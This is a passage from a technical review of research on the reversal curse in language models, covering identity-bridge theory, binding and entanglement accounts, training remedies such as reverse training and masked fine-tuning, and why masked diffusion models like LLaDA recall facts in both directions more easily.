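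The theorem assumes that the model is given the relation between "wife" and "husband", and shows that it can then infer which wife goes with which husband. This is still a real result, but it depends on the relation. A symmetric relation such as "spouse" is its own inverse, so its vector would have to equal its own negative. Only the zero vector does, and it already represents "name", so the model could not distinguish a question about Alice's spouse from one about Alice's name. The theorem also doesn't cover family chains, because someone who is both a parent and a child would belong to both groups.

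### The identity bridge in Llama

Ma and colleagues then tried the method on the 100 couples whose facts their Llama 3.2 model had failed to reverse. The full recipe has four kinds of sentence, which the training data phrases as questions and answers:

- The husband of Alice is Bob.
- The name of Alice is Alice.
- The husband of Bob's wife is Bob.
- The name of Alice's husband is Bob.

The test asks for the name of Bob's wife. Reversal accuracy rose from zero to about 50%, where guessing among the 100 women would give 1%. In the conference abstract, Ma and colleagues give 40%, the figure from the first version of the paper. That version also shows how much the wording matters:

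| Sentences added to the forward facts | Reversal accuracy |
|---|---|
| "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The name of Bob is Bob" | 0% |
| "The name of Alice is Alice" and "The husband of Bob's wife is Bob" | 6% |
| The same two, plus "The name of Alice's husband is Bob" | About 40% |

The plain identity statements, which are closest to the theorem, did not help. The model learned to copy whatever name followed "the name of", so it answered that the name of Bob's wife is Bob. With all three data sets, it made this mistake 100% of the time within a few training steps, and further training on the plain statements never corrected it. The last sentence in the recipe adds no new fact, but it helps because copying gives the wrong answer there.

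The failure is close to what the theory would predict without the opposite vectors. Llama may not represent "name" as the exact midpoint between "husband" and "wife", and the test question happens to begin with the same words as the identity statement for Bob.

The successes look fragile as well. Accuracy rose from zero to nearly 40%, but the loss on the test questions hardly fell, so the model often ranked the right token first only narrowly. Accuracy also fluctuated during training. The researchers chose the best settings from six learning rates and three high levels of weight decay. Strong weight decay fits the theory, since it too penalizes large weights, and it also mattered for the family-tree models in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*. The researchers also kept all the sentences about each couple in the same training batch, whereas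 ordinary text would scatter them.

Name length made the largest difference. Accuracy was close to 100% for one-token names and about 10% for three-token names. With ordinary first names, the model spent roughly the first 300 training steps learning to finish the answer once it had the beginning, and only then started to get the first token right. A model has the same difficulty finding the first word when it recites the line before a given one.

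### Do the added sentences give the answer away?

Ma and colleagues also give "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" as an example of an identity statement. This example looks suspicious because Alice's husband is Bob, so the sentence amounts to the reversed fact, "the wife of Bob is Alice". "The husband of Bob's wife is Bob" raises the same worry.

If the experimenters had shuffled the couples and married Alice to Tom, both sentences would still be in the data, word for word, because they hold for anyone who is married. They therefore contain no information about who is married to whom. All of that information comes from the forward facts and their restatement, where Alice precedes Bob.

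The added sentences do teach the model a rule about the relation, that "husband" is the inverse of "wife". They also give it practice with the phrase "Bob's wife", which appears again in the test question, and train it to produce the name "Alice", which forward facts never do. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that reversal requires that kind of training. A model that worked out internally who "Alice's husband" is could use the first sentence to practise going from Bob to Alice, though copying the name from the prompt would be easier.

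The model is not learning to reverse from forward facts alone, because it also relies on the extra sentences, though I would not say they covertly supply the reversed facts. Anyone adding these sentences has to know which names and relations need them, and it may then be simpler to write out the reversed facts.

### The link to out-of-context reasoning

Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from facts that were learned in training and are not in the prompt. The one-layer models of Huang and colleagues did this when they inferred a person's language from that person's city.

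Ma and colleagues prove that, in their one-layer model, reversal with identity statements is a problem of this type. They treat "Bob's wife" as a separate person. The training data includes the facts that Alice's husband is Bob, that Alice's name is Alice, and that the husband of "Bob's wife" is Bob. Because Alice and "Bob's wife" have the same husband, the model gives them the same name. The equivalence holds whenever the vector for "name" lies halfway between the vectors for the relation and its inverse. It also explains why the Llama recipe includes the roundabout sentence about Bob, which states the shared attribute directly.

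This kind of inference relies on resemblance, and it can go wrong. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five language models with seven to nine billion parameters on invented people. The training data gave two attributes for a fifth of the people and only the first for the rest. When the attributes were a city and its real language, the models ranked the right language first almost every time. But they also learned arbitrary pairings, such as a country with a programming language. Random guessing among the five possible answers would give the expected one an average rank of 2, counting from zero. The models did better than that in 17 of 20 tests with false or arbitrary pairings. Four examples of a pairing could be enough for a model to learn it.

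Inferring that two people are the same person because they share a relative is safe for married couples, since two women with the same husband are presumably the same woman. The inference can fail for children, because two people with the same father may be siblings with different names. The experiments with Llama used only one-to-one pairs, even in the parent-child version, so they did not test whether the model makes this mistake.

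The order of training may matter too. In *Feature Resemblance*, Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026) studied a simplified transformer that transfers an attribute from one entity to a similar one. The transfer worked if the model learned the similarity before the attribute, or learned both together. If it learned the attribute first, it could fit all its training data and still fail to transfer anything. They did not test reversal, but by analogy the model would need to learn who shares a husband either before it learns the names or at the same time. Keeping each couple's sentences in one batch would avoid the problem.

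### One entity, two representations

The identity-bridge theory assumes that a model uses the same vector for an entity when reading its name and when predicting it. Wang and Sun attribute the reversal curse partly to the lack of such a shared representation in real transformers.

They connect the reversal curse to the binding problem in cognitive science and neuroscience, the question of how a brain joins separately processed features, such as a colour and a shape, into one object. A language model would need to bind the Bob it reads about to the Bob it predicts. In "Alice's husband is Bob", the model reads Alice and predicts Bob, and a reverse query swaps the roles. If nothing in the network links the two versions of Bob, what it learns about one does not carry over to the other.

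Wang and Sun tested this by first letting transformers work with abstract concepts instead of names. Other entities appeared in facts stated in both directions, so the model could learn how the relations invert. The transformers could then learn to reverse facts they had seen in only one direction. With ordinary names, their accuracy on reversed facts was 0.0%.

Neither single tokens nor many reversible examples would explain the success alone. The 24-layer model of Zhu, Huang and colleagues failed with one token per entity, and the small model of Coda-Forno and colleagues failed despite seeing nearly all its facts in both directions. But these experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

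### Predicting a concept instead of a word

The next step was a model that reads names but predicts concepts. Wang and Sun based it on JEPA (Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture), a design in which a network predicts the internal representation of the missing part of its input, not the part itself. For a fact about two entities, it works roughly like this:

1. An encoder turns each name into a single vector.
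2. A predictor takes the vector for the first entity, together with the relation, and outputs a vector for the second.
3. Training brings that output close to the vector that the encoder produces from the second entity's name.

The model is now built to use the same vector for Bob as the target when it predicts him and as the input when it reads about him. It learned to reverse facts without training on reversed copies of them and without masking that lets it see later text.

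Wang and Sun measured the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking. A model that always ranks the right answer first scores 1, and one that always ranks it fourth scores 0.25. The score fell from 0.864 to 0.230 as the network got deeper, so a consistent representation is not enough for a model to reverse facts reliably.

### How one name's update disturbs another

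Wang and Sun blame the remaining errors on entanglement, meaning that a change to one concept's representation also changes others. A one-layer encoder is enough to show how this happens. Let the vector for entity $i$ be $h_i=Wx_i$, where $x_i$ describes the tokens in its name, and let $u_i$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_i$. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by $-\eta\,u_ix_i^\top$, and this moves the vector of another entity $j$ by

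$$\Delta h_j=-\eta\,(x_i\cdot x_j)\,u_i$$

If every entity had its own row in a table, $x_i\cdot x_j$ would be zero for different entities, and learning about one would not move another's vector. But "Ruth Abara" and "Ruth Vell" share one of their two tokens. If each $x$ has length 1 and weights the two tokens equally, the inner product is one half, so an update that moves Abara's vector also moves Vell's half as far in the same direction. Names that share more tokens interfere more. In a deeper encoder, even names with no tokens in common can interfere, because they pass through more shared weights.

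A wider network should reduce the overlap, but all the entities still share the same weights. Memory layers address the overlap more directly. Each layer holds a large table of keys and values and uses only the few entries whose keys best match the input. An update changes only those entries, and different entities can use mostly different ones. Adding memory layers improved reversal further, which supports the entanglement claim, although the layers also change the network's capacity and could help for that reason.

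### Arithmetic with stored facts

Wang and Sun also tried to show that reversal is useful for more than answering questions about couples. They used a large set of arithmetic problems that require a model to combine many stored facts. Suppose the model has learned that $p$ is 7 and that $p$ is 4 more than $q$. To find $q$, it must reverse the second fact, which gives $p$ in terms of $q$. It can then use $q=3$ to find further values.

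Working outwards from known facts in this way is called forward chaining, and the model did it with facts stored in its weights. It outperformed frontier language models that had the facts in their prompts and reasoned at length in text. The result shows that reversible storage can support long inferences, but the model was trained for this kind of problem, while the frontier models were general-purpose. The paper also dates from 2025, so current models may do much better.

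### How far the binding account reaches

Wang and Sun present the binding account as a conjecture, and their experiments support it mainly by showing that a model built to avoid the two problems can reverse facts. This doesn't establish that the same problems cause large pre-trained models to fail at reversal. JEPA changes the training objective along with the representation, so the experiments don't show that consistency alone produced the gain.

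The design is also not yet a usable language model. It outputs a vector, which must be compared with the vectors of known entities to find the answer. To write the name, it would need another component that turns concepts back into words. It would also have to identify which stretches of text name an entity, and which of them name the same one. In the experiments the facts come with their entities already separated, but in ordinary text "the first woman to travel to space", "Tereshkova" and "she" can all refer to the same person.

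## Which changes to training restore recall in both directions?

Most remedies for the reversal curse train the model to predict A when B is already in its context, which Coda-Forno and colleagues found necessary. They differ in how they do this and in their drawbacks.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Ruth Abara composed *Winter Harbour*", where the name is A and the title is B. Each method changes this sentence differently. An arrow means the model sees the text on the left and has to predict the text on the right.

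| Method | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Ruth Abara composed Winter Harbour |
| Token reversal | bour Har Winter composed ara Ab Ruth |
| Word reversal | Harbour Winter composed Abara Ruth |
| Entity-preserving reversal | Winter Harbour composed Ruth Abara |
| Random-segment reversal | Harbour / composed Winter / Ruth Abara |
| Permutation of meaningful units | Winter Harbour Ruth Abara composed |
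| Bidirectional attention | [blank] Abara composed Winter Harbour → Ruth |
| Masked fine-tuning | [blank] [blank] composed Winter [blank] → Ruth Abara composed Winter Harbour |
| In-context inference | Winter Harbour is a work by Ruth Abara |

(The second row assumes that "Abara" and "Harbour" are two tokens each. The slashes stand for a special separator token.)

### Training on the text backwards

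In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train a model on every text twice, once as written and once in reverse. They think of the reversed text as a second language. The model still predicts each token from the ones before it, so only the data changes.

They compared four ways to reverse a text. Token reversal and word reversal reverse everything, including names. Entity-preserving reversal uses a program to detect names and keeps the words of each name in their normal order. Random-segment reversal, which needs no such program, cuts the text at random into pieces of up to $k$ tokens and reverses the order of the pieces, with new cuts each time the model sees the text.

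Their simplest test used 10,000 pairs of made-up names. The training data stated every pair in the forward order and half of them in the reverse order too. The researchers then asked for the missing reversals:

| Training | Two-word names | Three-word names | Five-word names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Word reversal | 95.8% | 16.9% | 2.0% |
| Random segments of up to two words | 100% | 98.4% | 22.7% |
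| Random segments of up to three words | 100% | 100% | 79.2% |
| Random segments of up to five words | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Entity-preserving reversal | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Fully reversed text also reverses names, so it never trains the model to begin a name with its first word. The model apparently learned to convert short names between the two orders, but not long ones.

The same problem appeared with the biographies of 100,000 invented people that Allen-Zhu and Li had used. Given all six attributes and asked for the full name, the model trained with word reversal scored 0%, and the one trained with entity-preserving reversal scored 99.0%. When asked only for the last name, the word-reversal model scored 99.3% and the entity-preserving model 0.3%, because each could start a name only at the word where it had learned to start.

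No kind of reversal helped models name a person from a birth date alone. A perfect model could have scored about 52%, even though some people share a birth date. Golovneva and colleagues explain that the name comes near the end of a reversed biography, so the model learns to predict it from all the attributes together. This is a serious limitation for reverse training, since most real questions mention only one or two things about a person. Uniform-rate masking did much better on a similar question, though with a tenth as many people.

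The length of the preserved unit also matters for longer answers. After fine-tuning on the invented celebrities of Berglund and colleagues, a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model named the person from the description 89.7% of the time with entity-preserving reversal, 99.0% with random segments, and 0% with ordinary fine-tuning. For facts that put the description first, the model had to produce the description from the name. Entity-preserving reversal scored only 6.0% on this task because the program keeps names together but not descriptions, while random segments of up to 25 tokens scored 70.0%. In a smaller model, cutting the limit to five tokens lowered the random-segment score from 70.7% to 10.7%.

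*Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, from the same month, addresses this problem by using another language model to divide each sentence into its smallest meaningful units, which can be phrases as well as names. It then presents the units in their original order, in reverse or shuffled. Each sentence appears in only one of these orders at a time, so training takes the same amount of compute, apart from the division into units. Reversal accuracy came close to forward accuracy on the celebrity data. Golovneva and colleagues object that the result depends on the other model and its prompt, and doubt that the method would suit long pre-training documents.

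Reversed copies can also mislead the model, because a copy such as "Winter Harbour composed Ruth Abara" is a grammatical English sentence with the wrong meaning. Golovneva and colleagues expect the model to recognize reversed text from its syntax, which is reasonable for long sentences but less so for short ones. Marking the copies with special tokens, which worked for Kitouni and colleagues, is safer.

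### Reverse training from the start

Golovneva and colleagues also tried reverse training in pre-training, using models with 1.4 billion parameters. Reversing the text doubles the number of tokens, which makes a fair comparison difficult, so they trained two ordinary models. They trained the data-matched model on the same trillion tokens as the reverse-trained models, but only forwards, so it received half as much training. They trained the compute-matched model on two trillion tokens forwards, which took the same computation as reverse training but twice as much text.

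The test used real celebrities and their parents, without fine-tuning. A model passed a question if at least one of its ten answers was right. The last column gives the average score on nine common benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Pre-training | Names the parent | Names the child | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, compute-matched | 3.9% | 3.9% | 49.4% |
| Ordinary, data-matched | 2.7% | 3.2% | 47.5% |
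| Token reversal | 3.8% | 3.9% | 48.1% |
| Word reversal, with 5% entity-preserving | 3.8% | 10.4% | 47.6% |
| Random segments | 4.5% | 6.6% | 48.8% |

Detecting names in a trillion tokens takes a lot of compute, so the researchers used entity-preserving reversal for only 5% of the reversed text. Even so, this mixture raised the score for naming the child from 3.9% to 10.4%, and accuracy was still rising when training ended.

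The gain is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that reverse training removes the curse from real knowledge. The ordinary compute-matched model named parents as rarely as it named children, so there was almost no difference between the two directions for reverse training to reduce.

On the benchmarks, the model trained with random segments scored 0.6 points lower than an ordinarily trained model given the same computation, and 1.3 points higher than one given the same data. These are small differences between individual models. If they hold up, reverse training makes most sense for a developer who is running out of text rather than computing power.

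### Letting the model see what comes later

Lv and colleagues had already tried changing the attention pattern in 2023 with BICO, a method that lets every token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones during fine-tuning. Llama was not originally trained to attend to later tokens, so BICO gives each one the position information of an earlier token at the same distance. The method hides 15% of the tokens, and the model predicts them from the tokens on both sides. Half of the training steps use ordinary next-token prediction, because without these steps the models had trouble ending their answers. After fine-tuning, the model returns to its normal attention pattern.

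BICO raised accuracy on the reversed celebrity facts from 0% to 68.3% in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and to 71.7% in a 13-billion-parameter one. For facts that put the description first, it made the right description more probable but barely increased the number of exact answers. Lv and colleagues suspect this is because the model treats many descriptions as plausible for one person. The low masking rate may also contribute, because descriptions are long.

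Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*, found a way to restore recall in both directions without changing the attention pattern. They put a copy of the document in the prompt, with some of its tokens replaced by a mask token, and ask the model to restore the original. They compute the loss only on the target, which is the complete document. For each example, they mask a random share of the tokens, between 5% and 95%.

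This works in an ordinary left-to-right model because the masked copy comes before the answer. If the mask hides "Ruth Abara" and leaves "Winter Harbour", the model has already read the title when it begins its answer. It then has to produce "Ruth" followed by "Abara", just as it would for a reverse query. As with uniform-rate masking, nobody has to mark the names.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on the invented celebrities, on 100 invented biographies and on 94 Wikipedia articles about events in 2025. The scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B and measure how many of the correct answer's words appear in the response. Each cell gives the forward score, then the reverse score.

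| Facts | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ordinary, with paraphrases in the same order | Masked, without paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, name first | 37.4% / 0.0% | 91.0% / 0.4% | 65.8% / 94.9% |
| Celebrities, description first | 1.7% / 2.7% | 92.5% / 7.1% | 99.2% / 92.3% |
| Biographies | 12.1% / 0.2% | 96.2% / 0.1% | 97.1% / 59.8% |
| Wikipedia articles | 37.7% / 28.2% | 68.5% / 39.6% | 98.0% / 93.0% |

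Masked fine-tuning gave similar results in three other models with three to seven billion parameters, with reverse scores from 62% to 97%. The method also recovered descriptions from names, where BICO and entity-preserving reversal had failed.

The Wikipedia result is the most important here because earlier tests mostly used artificial sentences. The reported score is probably a little too favourable, as it is the best reached at any point in training. When training had converged, the reverse score was 88.3%, compared with 18.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

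A control experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers replaced the masked document in the prompt with random tokens, accuracy fell to the level of ordinary fine-tuning, so varying the prompt is not enough. Training also failed completely when the prompt showed the whole document, because the model could copy it. Hiding a fixed 50% or 75% of the tokens worked as well as hiding a random share.

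Entity-preserving reversal scored only 12.5% on the name-first celebrities in the same comparison. This is far below the result of Golovneva and colleagues, perhaps because Pan and colleagues used it with only one wording of each fact.

Masked fine-tuning puts two copies of the document in each example, so each training step takes about twice as much computation. The method also used 51 gigabytes of memory instead of 38. But the model needed fewer steps, and Pan and colleagues report that the total computation was about the same as for the alternatives. The data sets were small, so these figures don't show how much computation and memory the method would need in pre-training.

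### Writing the reversed facts out

The most direct remedy is to add the reversed facts to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues have a language model write them, since models can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt. In one prompt, they give the model a single sentence along with worked examples, such as going from "trillips are taller than zax" to "zax are shorter than trillips", and ask for everything that follows from the new sentence. In a second prompt, they include the whole training set and ask what follows from one document given all the others.

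Fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on the enlarged celebrity data raised reversal accuracy from near zero to almost perfect, about as high as when all the documents were in the prompt. On the nonsense comparisons, fine-tuning on enlarged data gave higher accuracy than putting the documents in the prompt. The added sentences probably remove the model's preference for names it had learned as answers, but that alone would only raise accuracy to chance, so the model must also have learned which name belongs to which description.

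The new sentences work best as separate training examples. If a document states a fact and then its reversal, the model can copy the name from the first sentence, so it learns less about recalling the name from the description. In tests on the larger set of nonsense facts, splitting documents into sentences consistently helped when the data included added inferences.

Pan and colleagues used another language model to write ten paraphrases of each Wikipedia article. Llama 3.1 scored 39.6% on reverse questions when the paraphrases kept the original order of the information, and 62.8% when they changed it. Its score on forward questions hardly changed. Rewording helps a model use a fact, but the model is better at recalling the fact in reverse when the order changes too.

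This approach shifts work from answering questions to preparing data. Putting the whole training set in the prompt takes especially large amounts of computation because the model has to reread the set for each document, so doubling the number of documents roughly quadruples the reading. The approach also requires guessing which inferences people will later need, and any mistake in the generated text becomes training data.

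In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) avoid the guess by retrieving the original training document when a question needs it. They trained a small transformer on a set of facts, nearly all of which appeared in both directions, a design that Coda-Forno and colleagues later used. During training and testing, they put a relevant document in the context along with some irrelevant ones. The model then answered questions about the missing reversals very well, while a model without retrieval scored close to zero.

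Retrieval worked this well only if some training documents contained both directions of a fact. Without them, accuracy was about 12% even with the right document in the context, so the model first had to learn how to use a fact it could see. The experiment also leaves out the hardest part of a real system, finding the right document. This may not be so hard for a reversed fact, because a text search can find *Winter Harbour* anywhere in a sentence.

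Retrieval doesn't change what the weights store about a fact, and it lengthens the prompt, so every question takes more compute to answer. It is probably the better choice when facts change often or nobody knows which questions will come up. Adding inferences to the training data makes more sense for a fixed set of facts that people will ask about many times.

### Does the model learn to reverse?

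Lv and colleagues argue that reversed training data encourages a model to memorize the reversed facts rather than reason about them. Ma and colleagues are harsher, writing that none of the earlier remedies resolved the curse in a reasonable way. Their criticism is fair if the aim is a model that works out "B is A" from "A is B", although their own identity statements also depend on how the data is worded. The criticism matters much less to someone who only wants correct answers.

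The criticism also applies to BICO, which trains the model to predict A from B for each fact. Lv and colleagues' own experiments with GLM, a family of language models, show how little carries over to new facts. GLM's developers pre-trained it by blank infilling, in which the model fills hidden stretches of text using the words on both sides. After fine-tuning on the celebrity data with the same objective, the two-billion-parameter model reached 88% reversal accuracy and the ten-billion-parameter model reached 74%. After fine-tuning with next-token prediction instead, both scored 0%.

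Golovneva and colleagues also found that a model still scored 0.0% on the names of the invented celebrities after ordinary fine-tuning, even though it had read a trillion tokens backwards in pre-training. Pre-training in both directions can help a model recall facts from the pre-training text, but it doesn't help with facts that the model later learns in one direction.

Developers have used a related objective to pre-train the released GLM models, including one with 130 billion parameters. Golovneva and colleagues worked at Meta, but they pre-trained their models for research. Even if a developer pre-trained a model with one of these methods, anyone who later fine-tuned it on new documents would also need to use one.

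| Remedy | Does training make the model predict A from B? | Must someone mark the entities? | Extra computation | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token or word reversal | Yes, but with the name backwards | No | Twice as many tokens | 1.4 billion parameters |
| Entity-preserving reversal | Yes | Yes, with a name detector | Twice as many tokens, plus the detector | 7 billion (1.4 billion in pre-training) |
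| Random-segment reversal | Yes, if the segments are long enough | No | Twice as many tokens | 7 billion (1.4 billion in pre-training) |
| Permutation of meaningful units | Yes | Yes, with another language model | Dividing every sentence into units | At least 7 billion |
| Bidirectional attention (BICO) | Yes, for hidden tokens | No | No extra text, but half the steps train on only 15% of the tokens | 13 billion |
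| Masked fine-tuning | Yes, when the mask hides A and leaves B | No | About twice as much per step, with fewer steps | 8 billion |
| In-context inference | Yes | No | Generating the inferences and training on them | Gemini 1.5 Flash (size undisclosed) |
| Retrieval of training documents | Not from B alone, because A is in the context | No | Longer prompts in training and for every question | A small model trained from scratch |

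## Why do masked diffusion models reverse facts more easily?

Masked fine-tuning and similar remedies train a left-to-right model to predict A from B. A masked diffusion model makes such predictions from the start of pre-training. LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter transformer described in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, reverses text better than comparable autoregressive models, though far from perfectly.

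### How LLaDA learns and writes

LLaDA's developers pre-trained it on 2.3 trillion tokens with uniform-rate masking, which Kitouni and colleagues had tested in small models. If $t$ is the masking rate drawn for a text, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\left[\frac1t\sum_{i}m_i\log p_\theta(x_i\mid\tilde x)\right]$$

where $\tilde x$ is the text with its gaps and $m_i$ is 1 if token $i$ is hidden and 0 otherwise. Dividing by $t$ keeps heavily masked texts, which have more terms in the sum, from dominating. The developers then fine-tuned LLaDA on 4.5 million prompts and responses, hiding tokens only in the responses.

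To answer a prompt, LLaDA starts with a response in which every token is hidden. Suppose the response has eight tokens and the model fills it in four steps. In the first step, it predicts all eight, keeps the two it is most confident about and hides the other six again. It then predicts those six with the two kept tokens visible, keeps two more, and continues until nothing is hidden. The model can therefore fill in the end of a name before the beginning.

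LLaDA's developers tested it on 496 pairs of consecutive lines from famous Chinese poems, without any further training:

| Model | Next line | Preceding line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 82.7% | 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 75.9% | 38.0% |
| LLaDA, 8 billion parameters | 48.8% | 42.4% |

LLaDA was almost as good at recalling the preceding line as the next one, while the other two models did half as well or worse in reverse. But LLaDA beat Qwen2.5 by only 4.4 percentage points on preceding lines. It had also memorized far fewer of the poems, probably because it was trained on much less text than Qwen2.5's 18 trillion tokens. The comparison doesn't include an autoregressive model trained on the same data as LLaDA, so some of the difference could come from the training text.

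### Two arrangements of the same blank

The usual explanation is that random masking covers the reverse direction, because it sometimes hides A and leaves B visible.

Jeon and colleagues object that the blank is to the left of B in such a training example but to the right of B in the reverse query. A model could learn to fill the first blank and still fail on the second, because the masking loss on the original sentence never covers the second arrangement. The blank is also on the right in the poem test, since LLaDA has to write the earlier line after the later one.

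Their answer starts from a one-layer masked diffusion model. At a blank in position $i$, the score of a candidate answer $A$ is

$$z_A=\sum_k\alpha_{i,k}\,Y_{A,x_k}$$

where $x_k$ is the token at position $k$. The number $Y_{A,B}$ measures how strongly seeing B supports the answer A. (The answer comes first in the subscript, the opposite of the convention in the table of links that Zhu, Huang and colleagues analysed.) The attention weight $\alpha_{i,k}$ determines how much the blank draws on position $k$.

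In many current models, position affects only the attention weights. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which LLaDA uses, rotates the vectors that attention compares but not the content it passes on, so the stored link $Y_{A,B}$ is the same number whether B is to the left or right of the blank. Jeon and colleagues describe this as shared storage with position-dependent routing.

### One training step, two lower losses

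This example again uses the four-token vocabulary of Abara, Harbour, Morrow and Vell, with all links at zero and every probability at 0.25. The training example hides "Abara" and shows "Harbour" to its right. Suppose the attention weight from the blank to Harbour is 0.5 in this arrangement and 0.3 in the reverse query, and that the other positions contribute nothing.

A gradient step of size 1 raises the link from Harbour to Abara by $0.5\times0.75=0.375$ and lowers Harbour's links to the other three tokens by 0.125 each. The probability of Abara rises from 0.25 to 0.30 in the trained arrangement. It also rises to 0.28 in the reverse query, because that query uses the same links with a smaller weight. After ten steps with the attention weights held fixed, the probability is 0.67 in the trained arrangement and 0.49 in the reverse query. In the left-to-right version of this example, the reverse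 probability was still exactly 0.25 after ten steps.

The general result compares the gradients of the two losses with respect to B's links, $Y_{:,B}$. With "tr" for the trained arrangement and "rev" for the reverse query, their inner product is

$$\alpha_{\text{tr}}\,\alpha_{\text{rev}}\Big[(1-p_{\text{tr}}(A))(1-p_{\text{rev}}(A))+\sum_{C\neq A}p_{\text{tr}}(C)\,p_{\text{rev}}(C)\Big]$$

Every factor is positive, so a small enough step that lowers the first loss also lowers the second, by roughly the step size times this expression. In the example, the predicted drop is 0.1125 and the actual drop is 0.110.

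Like the analysis by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, this result assumes that the links can be adjusted freely, and it covers only the update to B's links. Training also changes the attention weights, and those changes could help or hurt the reverse query. The result also doesn't predict how accurate the model will be or explain how the model learns that "child" is the inverse of "parent".

The reverse query also needs to give B enough attention. Under RoPE, Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores for the two arrangements are positively correlated on average, with a correlation of at least

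$$\frac2D\sum_{s=1}^{D/2}\cos(2\theta_s\Delta)$$

where $\Delta$ is the distance between the blank and B and $D$ is the length of the vectors. RoPE splits each vector into pairs of coordinates and rotates pair $s$ by an angle $\theta_s$ per position. Many pairs rotate so slowly that moving B to the other side hardly changes them. The bound never falls below 0.337 for distances up to 50 and the three vector lengths they checked.

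The proof assumes that, for every pair of coordinates, B's attention vector varies at least as much along the blank's vector as at right angles to it. In nine trained one-layer models, this was true of only 55% to 57% of the pairs. The measured correlations were still positive, and they are better evidence than the theorem.

### Changing how the model represents position

To test the account, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on sequences such as "d0D", in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital and zeros filled the other places. They then asked the models to fill in the lowercase letter when the blank came after the capital. They also tried replacing RoPE with learned absolute encodings and with ALiBi. Learned absolute encodings add a position vector to each token before attention, so position also affects the content. ALiBi leaves the token vectors unchanged and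 adds to each attention score a number that depends on the distance between tokens.

| Model | Length 10, trained order | Length 10, reversed | Length 20, trained order | Length 20, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, absolute encoding | 98.3% | 11.5% | 97.8% | 27.8% |
| Masked diffusion, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% | 97.4% | 55.7% |
| Masked diffusion, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
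| Autoregressive, GPT-2 type | 99.8% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.0% |

The account predicts this ranking. The model reverses facts poorly with absolute encodings, which make the stored content depend on position, and almost perfectly with ALiBi, under which the two attention scores differ only by a constant.

The ALiBi score calls for some caution because the sequences contain no relation word and the correct answer is the same in either order. A model that ignored order would also score perfectly, and it would be prone to over-reversal in ordinary language. Jeon and colleagues warn against reading the result as a general ranking of position encodings.

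RoPE's scores also show that reaching the stored link isn't enough to guarantee a correct answer. In the successful models examined, B received more attention than any other token in every reverse query, with a median weight of 0.57 to 0.83 depending on the length. Reversal accuracy was still only 34% to 56% across the four lengths tested. The other tokens also contribute to the scores and can favour a wrong answer.

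For a test at full scale, the researchers fine-tuned two masked diffusion models and three autoregressive ones on facts in one order. The table gives reversal accuracy:

| Model | Parents and children, parent first | Parents and children, child first | T-REx (entities and descriptions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B (masked diffusion) | 48.3% | 43.7% | 81.5% |
| Dream 7B (masked diffusion) | 50.0% | 54.0% | 35.0% |
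| Llama 3.1 8B (autoregressive) | 15.9% | 6.9% | 2.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (autoregressive) | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B (autoregressive) | 3.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

All five models scored at least 83% on forward queries for T-REx, so the autoregressive models had learned the facts. Dream's developers started from an autoregressive model, which may be why its results are less even. In both diffusion models, the probability of the right answer to the reverse query rose during training on forward facts, and the gradients for the two arrangements pointed in similar directions. Both findings fit the one-layer account but don't prove that the same mechanism operates in a deep network.

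### Broken names and unfamiliar questions

Masked diffusion models still miss about half the reverse queries about parents. To find out why, He et al. trained LLaDA in two stages on 1,513 facts about celebrities and their parents. In the first stage, the model filled random gaps in statements such as "A's parent is B". In the second, it was trained to answer "A's parent is whom?", with the question always visible and only the answer hidden.

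The DiffER paper attributes 26.97% of the errors to entity fragmentation, in which the model gets only part of a name right, such as "Charles Bhermerhorn" instead of "Charles Schermerhorn". Random masking often hides only part of a name, so DiffER hides the whole name whenever the mask hits any part of it. The full method also adds 200 facts in both orders and 200 exercises in naming the inverse relation.

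| Question | Direction | Ordinary training | Whole names masked | Full DiffER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | Forward | 92.00% | 96.23% | 97.75% |
| Whose child is A? | Forward | 24.45% | 26.57% | 28.08% |
| Whose parent is B? | Reverse | 24.92% | 25.18% | 26.31% |
| Who is B's child? | Reverse | 46.73% | 48.84% | 49.83% |

Masking whole names raised reversal accuracy by at most about two points. If partial names caused 27% of the errors on the last question, fixing all of those errors would have added about 14 points, so it fixed only a small part of the problem. The full method did slightly better, but it adds 200 of the same 1,513 facts in both orders. If the test included those 200, they could account for part of the gain.

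In the second row of the table, "Whose child is A?" gives A and asks for B, so it is a forward query, yet the model did as badly on it as on "Whose parent is B?". Much of the apparent reversal failure here is therefore a failure to handle new wording.

The wording of the practice questions had an even larger effect. When the model practised on "A is whose child?" instead, its accuracy on "Who is B's child?" fell from 46.73% to 0.26%, although the facts and their direction were the same. The model may have learned that a question containing "child" should be answered with a parent. The families are also real, so LLaDA may have known some of the answers from pre-training.

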